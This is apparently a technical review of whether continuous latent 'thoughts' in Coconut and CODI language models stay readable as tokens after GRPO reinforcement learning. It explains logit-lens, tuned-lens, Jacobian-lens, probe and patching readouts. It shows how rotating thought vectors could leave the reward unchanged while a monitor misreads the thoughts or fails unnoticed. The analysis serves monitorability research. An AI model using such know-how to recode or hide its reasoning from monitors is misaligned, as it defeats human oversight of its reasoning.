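# Do continuous thoughts stay readable as tokens after reinforcement learning?

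## Continuous thoughts, outcome-based reinforcement learning, and reading a thought as tokens

A continuous thought is a vector that a language model uses as an intermediate step of reasoning, in place of a written word. Most reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, which anyone with access can read. A model with continuous thoughts passes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers from one step to the next and returns to words only for the answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). Two months later, *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different way to train models to do this. Both groups found that they could turn some of the vectors back into words, and that the words often named quantities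 from the calculation.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Developers usually train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct results. The reward depends only on the result, not on whether a person can read the thoughts that led to it, so there is no guarantee that the thoughts can still be translated into words afterward. Very few experiments have compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

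### From hidden state to word, and past it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token with a learned vector called an embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the embeddings of the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

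After the final layer comes the output layer, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the last hidden state by this matrix gives one score per token (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hao and colleagues:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

Here h is the last hidden state at the current position and W is the output layer's matrix. In ordinary generation, the program picks one token from this distribution and uses that token's embedding as the next input.

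The pick throws information away. As Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, puts it in a study of latent reasoning in chess, the last hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, and the model discards everything except the one word it commits to. (Later positions can still draw on the lower layers' vectors through attention, so the loss is only partial.)

Coconut does not pick a token at each thinking step. Between the markers that open and close the thinking phase, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input embedding. If thinking starts at position i, the input sequence is e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, where e(x) is the embedding of token x. These hidden states have already passed through the model's final normalisation, which keeps them from growing too large. Hao and colleagues leave the next-token distribution undefined at the thinking positions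 because they do not intend the thoughts to map back to language. They note that softmax(W h) can still be computed there to inspect each thought as tokens, though the model does not use the result.

A hidden-state thought is the model's raw last hidden state, used without sampling. Other methods use a mixture thought, a weighted average of token embeddings, which is tied to the vocabulary by construction.

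### Coconut's staged curriculum

A model that has only ever received token embeddings as input has no use for a hidden state in their place. Coconut teaches it gradually, starting from problems with written solutions. In the first stage the model trains on the full written chain. At stage k, the first k written steps disappear and k × c thoughts stand in for them, where c is a number the experimenter chooses. For a problem whose solution is 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, with c = 2 and T for a thought, the training example changes like this:

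- Stage 0: question, 3×10=30, 8×5=40, 30+40=70, answer 70
- Stage 1: question, T T, 8×5=40, 30+40=70, answer 70
- Stage 2: question, T T T T, 30+40=70, answer 70
- Stage 3: question, T T T T T T, answer 70

Hao and colleagues used c = 2 and three such stages on GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. To handle problems with more than three steps, they then added a final stage that keeps the six thoughts and removes any remaining written steps. With n thoughts in the sequence, the model runs n + 1 times. The first n runs each produce one thought, and the last run produces the predictions used to compute the training loss.

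The loss covers only the remaining text, not the question or the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective encourages a thought to help predict what comes later, not to compress the written step it replaces. In stage 1 above, the loss does not directly train the two thoughts to encode "30", and the next line, 8 × 5 = 40, does not need it. The line after that uses 30 as an operand, so learning to predict that line encourages the thoughts to encode it. If someone later decodes the thought and finds "30" near the top of the list, that is a by-product of training on text that needed the number.

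Coconut's accuracy still depends heavily on the written steps. With GPT-2, a small, old language model, Coconut reached 34.1% on GSM8k. A version that skipped the stages and went directly to six thoughts and an answer reached 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answered without reasoning. A model that wrote out its full reasoning reached 42.9%.

Hao and colleagues ran two controls that help show what the thoughts themselves contribute. Both used the same curriculum, but one replaced each thought with a fixed "pause" token and the other put nothing there. On GSM8k, the pause version scored 24.1% and the version with nothing scored 21.6%. Coconut scored about ten points higher than the pause version, so the vectors seem to add that much beyond what extra positions give. On ProsQA, a logic dataset where the model must find a path through linked category statements, the pause version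 scored 96.6% and Coconut 97.0%. Most of the benefit there must come from the training schedule, since a token that is the same for every problem does almost as well.

### CODI's single-stage self-distillation

CODI is not a curriculum. It has no stages and never swaps written steps for thoughts one at a time. Shen and colleagues train one model on two tasks at once, from start to finish. In the teacher task, the model reads the question and learns to produce the written steps and the answer. In the student task, the same model, with the same weights, reads the question, generates six thoughts and learns to produce the answer. A third term in the loss ties the tasks together:

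L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

L_KD = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|, summed over the M layers

The hidden states in L_KD come from a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins. The teacher's hidden state there reflects all the written steps, because the teacher has already attended to them. Shen and colleagues use a simplified model of attention to argue that the written steps roughly add a shift to this state, and that the student can learn the shift by reducing the distance between its state and the teacher's. They hold the teacher's state fixed in this term, so only the student's state moves. They also divide the distance at each layer by the spread of the teacher's values, because magnitudes differ a lot between layers.

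Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the teacher's text because a teacher that had just written "30+40=70" could copy the 70 to the colon and carry no trace of the reasoning. Leaving the last step in lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distance term instead lowered it to 24.5%. The full method's 43.7% was close to the 44.1% for written reasoning in their set-up. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B the gap was wider, with 55.6% for the full method and 61.6% for written reasoning.

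CODI constrains the thoughts even less directly than Coconut does. The matching happens at the colon, after the last thought, and the answer loss comes later still. Shen and colleagues list this as a weakness: the training signal for the first thought has to travel back through six or more steps. No term compares a thought with a written step. (A later variant, SIM-CoT, does add one, training a small decoder to reconstruct each written step from its thought.)

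CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network, followed by normalisation, before feeding it back into the model. Shen and colleagues decode the last hidden state by multiplying it with the vocabulary embeddings, but the model continues from the transformed vector. In principle, further training could leave the hidden state readable while the small network stops passing its content on.

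### What GRPO rewards

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only a checkable result, such as a correct final answer. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of outputs. A scoring rule gives each output a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

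Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

rᵢ is the reward of output i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and four outputs earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 when dividing by group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies. The two correct outputs get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1.

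If only one of the four had been correct, it would have received about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal.

Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. GRPO then adjusts the model using the ratio of the updated model's probability for a token to the old model's. A positive advantage favours ratios above 1, and a negative advantage favours ratios below 1. GRPO clips the ratio to remove the incentive to move it far in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs per question.

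All of this assumes that each step of the output has a probability. A written token has one because the model samples it from the softmax distribution. But the model computes a hidden-state thought directly, producing the same vector every time for a given prompt and set of weights, so there are no probabilities to use in GRPO's ratio. According to *SLPO* (2026), latent reasoning bypasses the vocabulary distribution and so removes the likelihood that reinforcement learning needs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) identifies determinism as the main obstacle to exploring better thoughts.

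If the four sampled answers come from a Coconut model instead, they all follow the same six vectors, because they share the same question, and they can differ only from the first written token onward. The +1s and −1s therefore can't compare a good line of thought with a bad one, since the group contains only one. The thoughts may still change during training. The answer's probability depends on them, and they are differentiable, so a gradient can flow from the answer tokens back through the vectors if the implementation allows it. But that gradient only pushes the thoughts to make correct answers more likely.

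Researchers have worked around this by adding randomness. *Beyond Imitation* describes earlier work that adds Gaussian noise to each thought, so the noisy vector has a probability density that GRPO can raise or lower. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) randomly switches off parts of the network, records which parts, and switches off the same ones during the update.

### Reading a thought as tokens

"Readable" is meaningful only for a specified readout, the method used to convert a continuous thought into tokens. Token alignment is the degree to which the tokens from that readout correspond to the reasoning step the thought represents. This is the property at issue after reinforcement learning.

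**The logit lens** is the simplest readout. It works by applying the output layer directly to a hidden state from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, and looking at which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*.

In a toy example, the vocabulary is "30", "40" and "plus", and each hidden state has two numbers. The output layer's rows are (1, 0) for "30", (0, 1) for "40" and (−1, 1) for "plus". For a thought h = (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −1. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives 70.5% for "30", 25.9% for "40" and 3.5% for "plus", so the lens decodes the thought as "30".

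Rotating the thought by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2). The scores become −1, 2 and 3, and the lens assigns "plus" a probability of 72%. The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers the original vector exactly. If the later computation has adapted to the rotated vectors, the model will behave just as before. nostalgebraist made the same observation about layers, noting that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, but the lens would fail.

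The logit lens's known failures come mostly from skipping layers, but a continuous thought is a last hidden state, so reading it this way skips none. The lens gives the distribution the model would have sampled from if it had been writing text. However, no training has made this distribution meaningful at thinking positions. If the top tokens include the expected step across many problems, that is good evidence of token alignment, and the evidence is stronger when fewer top tokens are accepted. A failure to match establishes much less, as the quarter-turn shows. Neither result establishes whether the model uses the content.

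**The tuned lens** adds a fitted translation step to the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable on several models. On two of them, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They therefore add a matrix A and an offset b for each layer and apply the output layer to A h + b. They keep the model frozen and choose A and b to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution.

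That target makes the tuned lens awkward to use on continuous thoughts. At the last layer there is nothing to correct, and at lower layers the lens is trained to predict the last layer's distribution. If reinforcement learning has scrambled that distribution at the thinking positions, a tuned lens refitted there in the standard way will reproduce the scrambled output. Fitting the lens to the known reasoning steps would avoid this, but would make it a probe.

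Belrose and colleagues also measured how well a lens works after its model is trained further. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra error. This is mildly encouraging for readouts in general, but Vicuna was instruction-tuned on ordinary text, and neither model had continuous thoughts.

**The Jacobian lens** is newer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector alters another. The lens uses the effect of a hidden state at layer ℓ on the final-layer states at the same position and all later ones, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

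J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

The top tokens are the ones that the hidden state makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. The lens can therefore detect content that the model represents but is not about to write. The basic version covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

Averaging also has a drawback, because an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady from one token position to the next, and similar across contexts. The lens would therefore tend to weaken intermediate results that matter for only a step or two, which are the sort of content one hopes to find in a thought.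 The average Jacobian is also specific to one checkpoint (one saved state of the model's weights), as *U-Space* (2026) notes, so a fair comparison after reinforcement learning requires fitting a new one.

**A linear probe** reads a thought without using the model's output layer. The researcher collects thoughts from many problems, labels each with a fact such as the first intermediate result, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. Success on new problems shows that a linear map can extract the fact from the thought, but not that the model itself does so. Belrose and colleagues repeat a known warning that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance. Failure shows only that this probe, trained on this much data, did not find the fact.

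**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses the content of an internal vector. The researcher runs the model on one problem, replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from another problem, and lets the run continue. If the answer changes as expected from the new content, the model depends on that content. According to Kshirsagar, patching gives causal evidence, while lenses and probes give correlational evidence. But patching does not put the content into words, so it can complement the readouts but not replace them.

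Ablation is a cruder related test that removes the vector or sets it to zero. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models and counted how often the answer changed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ended the thinking phase early and checked whether the answer stayed the same. These tests are easy to run, but a model may never have received an all-zero input in training, and it can fail for that reason alone. A thought from another problem is a fairer replacement because it looks like a normal input and differs mainly in content.

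### Four things that can happen to a thought

After reinforcement learning, a thought could be in one of four states. It could be still aligned, meaning the old readout gives the right tokens and the model uses them. It could be recoded, meaning it keeps its information in a form the old readout no longer translates correctly. It could be empty, meaning it carries little or no information about the particular problem. Or it could be bypassed, meaning a researcher can decode its content but that content does not influence the answer.

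| State after RL | Readout used before RL | Readout or probe refitted after RL | Swap in another problem's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still aligned | Gives the right step | Gives the right step | Answer changes |
| Recoded | Gives wrong or meaningless tokens | Gives the right step | Answer changes |
| Empty | Gives nothing specific to the problem | Gives nothing specific to the problem | Answer stays |
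| Bypassed | May give the right step | Gives the right step | Answer stays |

No single column is enough to identify a thought's state. If the logit lens stops working, the thoughts may be recoded, with the reasoning still there but no longer visible to the lens, or empty, with the reasoning no longer in them. If the lens keeps working, the thoughts may still be bypassed, so that the readable words don't affect the answer. *The Weight of Silence* and a handful of other studies run causal tests, and many papers show decoded tokens, but distinguishing the four states requires both a readout and a swap on the same thoughts.

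*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that deleting all the thoughts from Coconut models on ProsQA changed at most 1.0% of predictions across four model families, so the thoughts were not driving the answers. Deletion alone cannot show whether the thoughts were empty or held information the models didn't use. Answering that would require probing them. These models had not been trained with reinforcement learning, which is a reason to also run every test on the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a study could attribute an effect of the original training to the reward.

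Some cases don't fit neatly into one row. If a swap changes the answer but no readout finds anything, it is sensible to classify the thought as recoded, in a form the available readouts miss. Swapping one thought out of six may have no effect because another carries the same number, so it is safer to swap all six before classifying a thought as bypassed. The states also come in degrees. Li and colleagues found that some thoughts in a sequence mattered much more than others, so a single model could well contain thoughts in several of the four states.

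### Why monitors care

People who want to supervise AI systems have come to rely on reading the chain of thought, where a model will sometimes write that it is exploiting a leaked answer, for instance. Continuous thoughts remove that text, and translating them back into words is one possible replacement. If reinforcement learning recoded the thoughts, a monitor built on the logit lens would fail in a way people could notice. It would be worse if the thoughts stayed readable but the model no longer used them, because the monitor would then fail unnoticed. Another option is to probe the model's activations. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could detect a model's reliance on a hint in the question, and found that probes on the activations at the answer tokens performed most consistently for both written and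 continuous reasoning. Their models were small and had learned from worked examples without reinforcement learning, so the result does not yet show how any of these monitors would perform after it.

Evidence that frontier models already reason in something like continuous thoughts comes from press reports, not developer disclosures. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) says The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth".

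## What an outcome reward fixes in a thought vector and what it leaves free

Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities earn the same average outcome reward, even if they compute different vectors along the way. The reward therefore constrains only a thought's effect on the answer. A thought can keep that effect while no longer matching the words a person would use for the step. How likely training is to produce such thoughts depends partly on how the reward signal reaches them.

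### How the reward reaches a thought

GRPO adjusts the probabilities of sampled outputs, but a hidden-state thought isn't sampled, so it has no probability to adjust. Developers can let gradients flow from the answer back through the thoughts, block those gradients, or sample the thoughts so that they have probabilities.

When gradients flow through the thoughts, GRPO still scores only the written tokens. Write a for the answer, θ for the model's weights, h₁ to hₙ for the thoughts and A for the advantage. Leaving out clipping, the update is proportional to

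A × [ ∂log p(a)/∂θ + Σ (∂log p(a)/∂hₜ)(dhₜ/dθ) ]

The first term is the weights' direct effect on the answer with the thoughts fixed, and the sum is their effect through the thoughts. For one question, ∂log p(a)/∂hₜ gives a single direction, and moving the thought at right angles to it doesn't change the probability of the answer, to a first approximation. A GPT-2 thought has 768 numbers, so 767 directions are free for that question. The actual freedom is much smaller, because the same weights also have to produce thoughts for every other question.

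*LANTERN* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) describes training of this kind for a vision-language model whose thoughts stand for regions of an image. Small weight updates can shift these thoughts a long way, which distorts GRPO's probability ratios, so the method records the thoughts during sampling and reuses the same vectors during the update. But the recorded vectors are constants. In a Coconut-style model, the last hidden state affects later positions only as the next input, so reusing recorded vectors blocks gradients along that path unless the program reconnects it. Gradients can still reach the weights through attention to the thinking positions, but this gives weaker control over the vector that the logit lens reads.

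*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blocks the gradient at the thoughts of its Switch model, which removes the sum altogether. The thoughts still change, because the same layers compute both the thoughts and the answer. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, each thought moves by roughly (dh/dθ)Δθ. This movement is a side effect, since the written tokens alone determine Δθ. If it makes answers worse, later updates can adjust the computation at the text positions to suit the new thoughts, but no gradient corrects the thoughts themselves.

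Sampling gives the reward its most direct hold on a thought. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, do this for ordinary Coconut and CODI models with their method, SLPO. They run each thinking step four times with different parts of the network switched off, and take the mean μ and variance σ² of the resulting vectors. They then score the thought h that the model actually used as if it came from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions:

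log π(h) = −(d/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²)

With the variance fixed, a positive advantage pulls the mean μ toward the sampled thought h, and a negative one pushes it away. So if a noisy thought leads to a correct answer, the model learns to produce something closer to it next time. But the formula depends on h only through its distance from μ, which stays the same if both vectors rotate together, so it doesn't favour the coordinates that the output layer uses.

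*Latent-GRPO* (2026) also samples its thoughts, but it builds them as mixtures of token embeddings, so its likelihood is already in terms of tokens. The argument below applies to hidden-state thoughts.

### Rotating a thought without changing the answer

In the earlier toy example, rotating a thought left the model's behaviour unchanged if the later computation adapted to it. To see what that adaptation involves, let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity, and let M be the first matrix that later layers apply to the thought. Suppose training changes the model so that it produces Rh wherever it used to produce h, and also changes M to MRᵀ. Then

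(MRᵀ)(Rh) = Mh

Everything computed from Mh stays the same, including the answer, its probability and the reward. The logit lens still uses the output layer W, so its reading changes from softmax(Wh) to softmax(WRh).

To see the effect in two dimensions, suppose the vocabulary is "3" and "7", with output rows (1, 0) for "3" and (0, 1) for "7". The thought (4, 0) gets scores of 4 and 0, so the lens assigns "3" a probability of 98.2%. If M is the identity matrix and the remaining layers add 5 to the number they receive, the answer is 8.

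Rotating the thought 90 degrees anticlockwise moves it to (0, 4). The scores become 0 and 4, and the lens gives "7" a probability of 98.2%. The new M, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), maps (0, 4) back to (4, 0), so the remaining layers receive the same input as before and the answer is still 8. Someone monitoring the model through the lens would see the wrong number, with the same probability the right one had before.

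A thought that originally meant "7" turns from (0, 4) to (−4, 0), which gets scores of −4 and 0. The lens reads this as "7" too, again at 98.2%. Because it now gives "7" for both problems, the thoughts seem to carry no information, but they have only been recoded. The two vectors are as far apart as they were before the turn, and a readout refitted to WRᵀ would recover both numbers.

Some measurements of the thoughts' geometry would also fail to detect the change. You et al. compare thoughts before and after reinforcement learning using the cosine distance between successive thoughts and the number of independent directions they span. Applying the same rotation to every thought changes neither measurement.

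This algebra shows that a model with unreadable thoughts and an unchanged reward can exist, but not that training would find it. The way Coconut learns gives some reason to doubt that it would. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) proves that each stage of Coconut's curriculum amounts to a compression problem in which the thought must keep as much information as possible about the remaining written steps while limiting how much it retains about the removed ones. Rotating a vector does not change how much information it carries, so this form of the supervised objective, like the reward, does not favor any particular coordinates. Yet Hao and colleagues could decode some of the resulting thoughts, so something other than the objective must have kept them readable. The most likely explanation is that the model started out writing text and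 kept using the same weights for it, and both remain true during reinforcement learning.

### Which rotations a real transformer allows

*QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing models, relies on a theorem that a transformer's weights and the activations between its blocks can be rotated together without changing the output. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), a paper on how to tell whether one model derives from another, proves that a rotated model gives identical outputs on every input and points out that the change can therefore go unnoticed.

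But this symmetry does not break the logit lens. According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, the computation stays exact only if the embeddings, every layer and the output layer all share one rotation. The new output layer is then WRᵀ, and applying it to the new thought gives (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh, so the current model's output layer gives the same tokens as before. A monitor would misread the thought only if it used a saved copy of the old output layer.

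To make the lens fail, the model has to rotate its thoughts without changing its text. That is harder, because the same final layers compute both. They would have to apply the rotation only at thinking positions, and the first layers would have to undo it only when the input is a thought. Coconut has no separate component for either task. CODI has one for undoing the rotation, a small network that transforms each thought before feeding it back. Because this network runs only on thoughts, its first matrix can absorb Rᵀ without affecting the text. The shared layers would still have to produce the rotation. Inferring from the architecture alone, this suggests that CODI's thoughts are easier to recode than Coconut's, other things being equal.

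Normalisation narrows the options further. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm is not compatible with arbitrary rotations, because a rotation preserves a vector's length but generally not that average. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting anything. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that attention scores survive any rotation under RMSNorm if it has one scale factor for the whole vector. A separate learned factor for each coordinate leaves fewer exact symmetries. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works with changes that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. For LayerNorm, it works with changes that reorder the coordinates and flip either all the signs or none.

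The quarter-turn above swaps two coordinates and flips one sign, so it belongs on the RMSNorm list but not the LayerNorm list. A plain swap belongs on both, and it would make the lens decode every "3" as "7" and every "7" as "3". These lists cover only exact symmetries. A model could also lose a little accuracy from an approximate rotation and recover it by adjusting other weights.

### What a KL penalty covers

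GRPO usually includes a KL penalty for drift from a reference model, which compares the two models' next-token distributions. If the program computes it only at text positions, the penalty does not rule out these rotations. The rotated model has the same text distributions as the original, so the penalty is zero however far the thoughts have rotated.

This assumes that the reference model computes its own thoughts. A program could instead feed it the current model's thoughts, for example when replaying recorded vectors. In the toy example, the reference model would then receive (0, 4), treat it as 7 and answer 12. The two answer distributions would differ sharply, so the penalty would be large. A text-only penalty can thus constrain the thoughts indirectly, by keeping them in a form that the reference model can still use. It therefore matters which thoughts the reference model receives, and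 a paper's formula may not specify this.

| Method | How the reward reaches the thoughts | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Viveiros and colleagues | Gradients from the text, with recorded thoughts replayed | Text positions, against a reference model |
| Yang and colleagues | Shared weights only | Text positions, against the previous version of the model |
| You and colleagues | Gaussian score on sampled thoughts | None |
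| *Latent-GRPO* | Likelihood of sampled token mixtures | Text positions and thoughts |

To save memory, Yang and colleagues measure the model's drift from its previous version, which is updated after every step. This discourages large jumps, but the penalty never builds up if the model moves slowly in one direction. Measuring drift from a fixed version would at least track the total change in the text.

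*Latent-GRPO* can include the thoughts in its penalty because each one has a distribution over tokens. Developers could similarly penalise changes in softmax(Wh) for hidden-state thoughts, which would directly oppose the rotation.

Even if a thought stays readable, the readable part may not be the part that drives the answer. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of directions dominates the embedding matrices of several language models. GPT-2 and some other models reuse the embedding matrix as the output layer. In such a model, a thought could move a long way along the weak directions while its token scores barely changed. The lens would then keep showing the old step while the content that drives the answer lay in the weak directions. This possibility is an inference, and detecting it would require a swap test.

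### Why the thoughts might stay where they are

If rotating the thoughts leaves the reward unchanged, the gradient along that rotation is zero, so the reward allows the thoughts to rotate but does not cause them to. This holds for each rollout as well as on average, so randomness in which answers the model samples does not rotate the thoughts either. Optimisers such as Adam can still introduce a small push along the rotation, because they rescale the gradient of each weight separately.

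A large rotation also requires a large change in the weights. Rotating every plane of the space by an angle φ changes M by 2 sin(φ/2) times its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the toy example, the lens's output switches from "3" to "7" at 45 degrees, which requires a change of 77%. A change of 1% allows a rotation of about 0.6 degrees, which would hardly affect the lens's output.

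Training could change M less by rotating only the plane that separates two particular tokens. If M spreads its weight evenly over 768 dimensions, a 45-degree rotation in one plane changes M by about 4%. That would make one pair of numbers hard to tell apart and leave the others readable. So a rotation of the whole space seems unlikely in a short training run, while a few selective distortions are more plausible.

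Reinforcement learning tends to take small steps. Yang and colleagues, You and colleagues, and *Latent-GRPO* all use a learning rate of 0.000001. The earlier supervised stages in *Latent-GRPO* used rates 50 and 300 times higher. Small steps can add up, and You and colleagues allow up to 40,000. Kshirsagar measured how much the weights actually changed in the chess model discussed later.

Replaying recorded thoughts also adds some resistance to rotation. Those thoughts stay unrotated within an update, so weights that already undo a rotation would give the wrong text probabilities. The written tokens hold the output layer in place throughout, because the model still uses it to write answers.

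Small updates are only partly reassuring, because the thoughts can still drift, as Viveiros and colleagues found. Each thought is the input to the next, so a change can grow along the chain. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.2, a shift in the first thought is about 2.5 times larger by the sixth. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to 59% of its original size. These factors are made up, but they illustrate how a tiny change in the weights could noticeably change the later thoughts. Such a change need not be a rotation or preserve the answer.

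### What could push the thoughts away from words

Rotating a thought vector doesn't change the reward if later layers undo the rotation. Any push toward such a rotation must therefore come from a change that does affect the answer, or from a side effect of training.

An outcome reward could favour thoughts that are hard to put into words. On a search problem, for example, it could favour thoughts that keep several possible next steps open. Zou and colleagues measure how far a model commits to one step by the probability of the most likely token, which they call the Symbolic Index. When this index is low, no single token describes the thought well. The top few tokens might still list the options, so a low index does not by itself make a thought unreadable.

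On arithmetic the pressure may run the other way. Choosing a token removes small errors, because a slightly noisy "30" and a clean "30" have the same embedding. Continuous thoughts carry the error forward. In Zou and colleagues' model, each step adds fresh noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions and multiplies existing errors by a factor L. After M steps, the expected squared error is

dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

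After six steps this comes to about 3.8 times the error of a single step if L is 0.9, and 18 times if L is 1.2. A reward for correct sums could therefore favour thoughts that clearly encode one number, which should be easier to decode. The theory covers supervised training, so applying it to rewards is an inference. If that inference holds, reinforcement learning could make thoughts less readable on one kind of task and more readable on another.

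The mismatch between hidden states and token embeddings is another possible source of pressure. Deng and colleagues compared the two sets of vectors in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, and in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder mathematics. The sets occupied clearly separate regions, with different means and variances. Pretraining calibrates the early layers and their normalisation only on embeddings, and they suggest this is one reason for Coconut's limited accuracy.

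To test the effect of the mismatch, they replaced token mixtures with raw hidden states within their own training method, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 79.8% to 67.8%. The comparison supports the view that the form of the input matters, but the two versions differ in more than their distance from the embeddings. They measured the separation in ordinary language models, before any training with thoughts, whereas Coconut's curriculum gives the early layers a chance to adapt.

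Training on the reward could reduce any remaining mismatch, since thoughts that the early layers can use better should lead to more correct answers. The effect on readability is unclear. If a model uses one matrix for both embeddings and output, a thought that moves toward the embedding of "30" will usually score higher on "30", and the lens readout will improve. If the matrices are separate, a vector that works well as input may decode to nonsense through the output matrix.

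Exploration could also shift the thoughts. According to *Latent-GRPO*, supervised training creates a limited region of valid thoughts, and unconstrained noise during reinforcement learning pushes thoughts out of it. The model then has to continue from vectors it never learned to use, and often fails to stop generating. The evidence is indirect, because *Latent-GRPO* treats any rollout that reaches the length limit as having probably left the region and does not measure where its thoughts are. Training with ordinary GRPO did consistently collapse, which fits this explanation.

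It also fits a second problem that *Latent-GRPO* identifies, this time by derivation. An earlier method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each token in a mixture. When the resulting margin for a token is Δ, the update to its log-probability is proportional to

A × (1 − exp(−Δ))

With an advantage of +1 and a margin of −0.5, this equals −0.65, so the update makes one of the rollout's ingredients less likely even though the rollout was correct. A standard Gumbel variable is negative about 37% of the time, so more than a third of the ingredients are initially pushed in the wrong direction. When *Latent-GRPO* removed its correction for this, accuracy fell sharply and training eventually collapsed. Bad updates could explain much of the instability without assuming a valid region.

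*Latent-GRPO* also warns that the average of two good thoughts may not be a good thought. In the earlier word problem, a model could sensibly begin by computing either 30 or 40. If both choices lead to correct answers, the reward reinforces both, and a model that must produce one vector may settle somewhere between them. Zou and colleagues see holding two options at once as the strength of continuous reasoning, but *Latent-GRPO* argues that the later layers may be unable to continue from the blend. The lens would show two half-probable numbers whether or not they can. *Latent-GRPO*'s evidence comes from mixture thoughts, and hidden-state thoughts may behave differently.

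Later training can also remove the supervision that constrained the thoughts. In their supervised stage, Viveiros and colleagues penalise the distance between each thought and the features of the image region it represents. They deliberately omit this penalty from their reinforcement learning objective to test whether rewards can move thoughts from faithful copies of the image toward whatever helps with the task. A Coconut or CODI model that is then trained only on final answers likewise loses the written steps that gave its thoughts their content.

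Finally, the model may stop relying on its thoughts. If it can get the answer directly from the question, ∂log p(a)/∂hₜ is close to zero in every direction, and the reward no longer helps preserve any of the thought's content. The reward also stops preserving content once every rollout in a group is correct. Other updates can still change the shared weights and gradually erase the content, leaving empty thoughts, or the content can survive unused, leaving bypassed ones. This seems especially likely with reinforcement learning on easy problems, and it can happen without any rotation.

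## How readable Coconut and CODI thoughts are before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can destroy readability only if a model already has it. Small Coconut and CODI models that learn arithmetic have fairly readable thoughts, since the logit lens recovers the expected intermediate results for most of the problems they get right. On logic puzzles, the same kinds of model barely use their thoughts, and the results for larger models are less encouraging. None of the models in this section went through reinforcement learning after learning to use thoughts.

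### One problem, thought by thought

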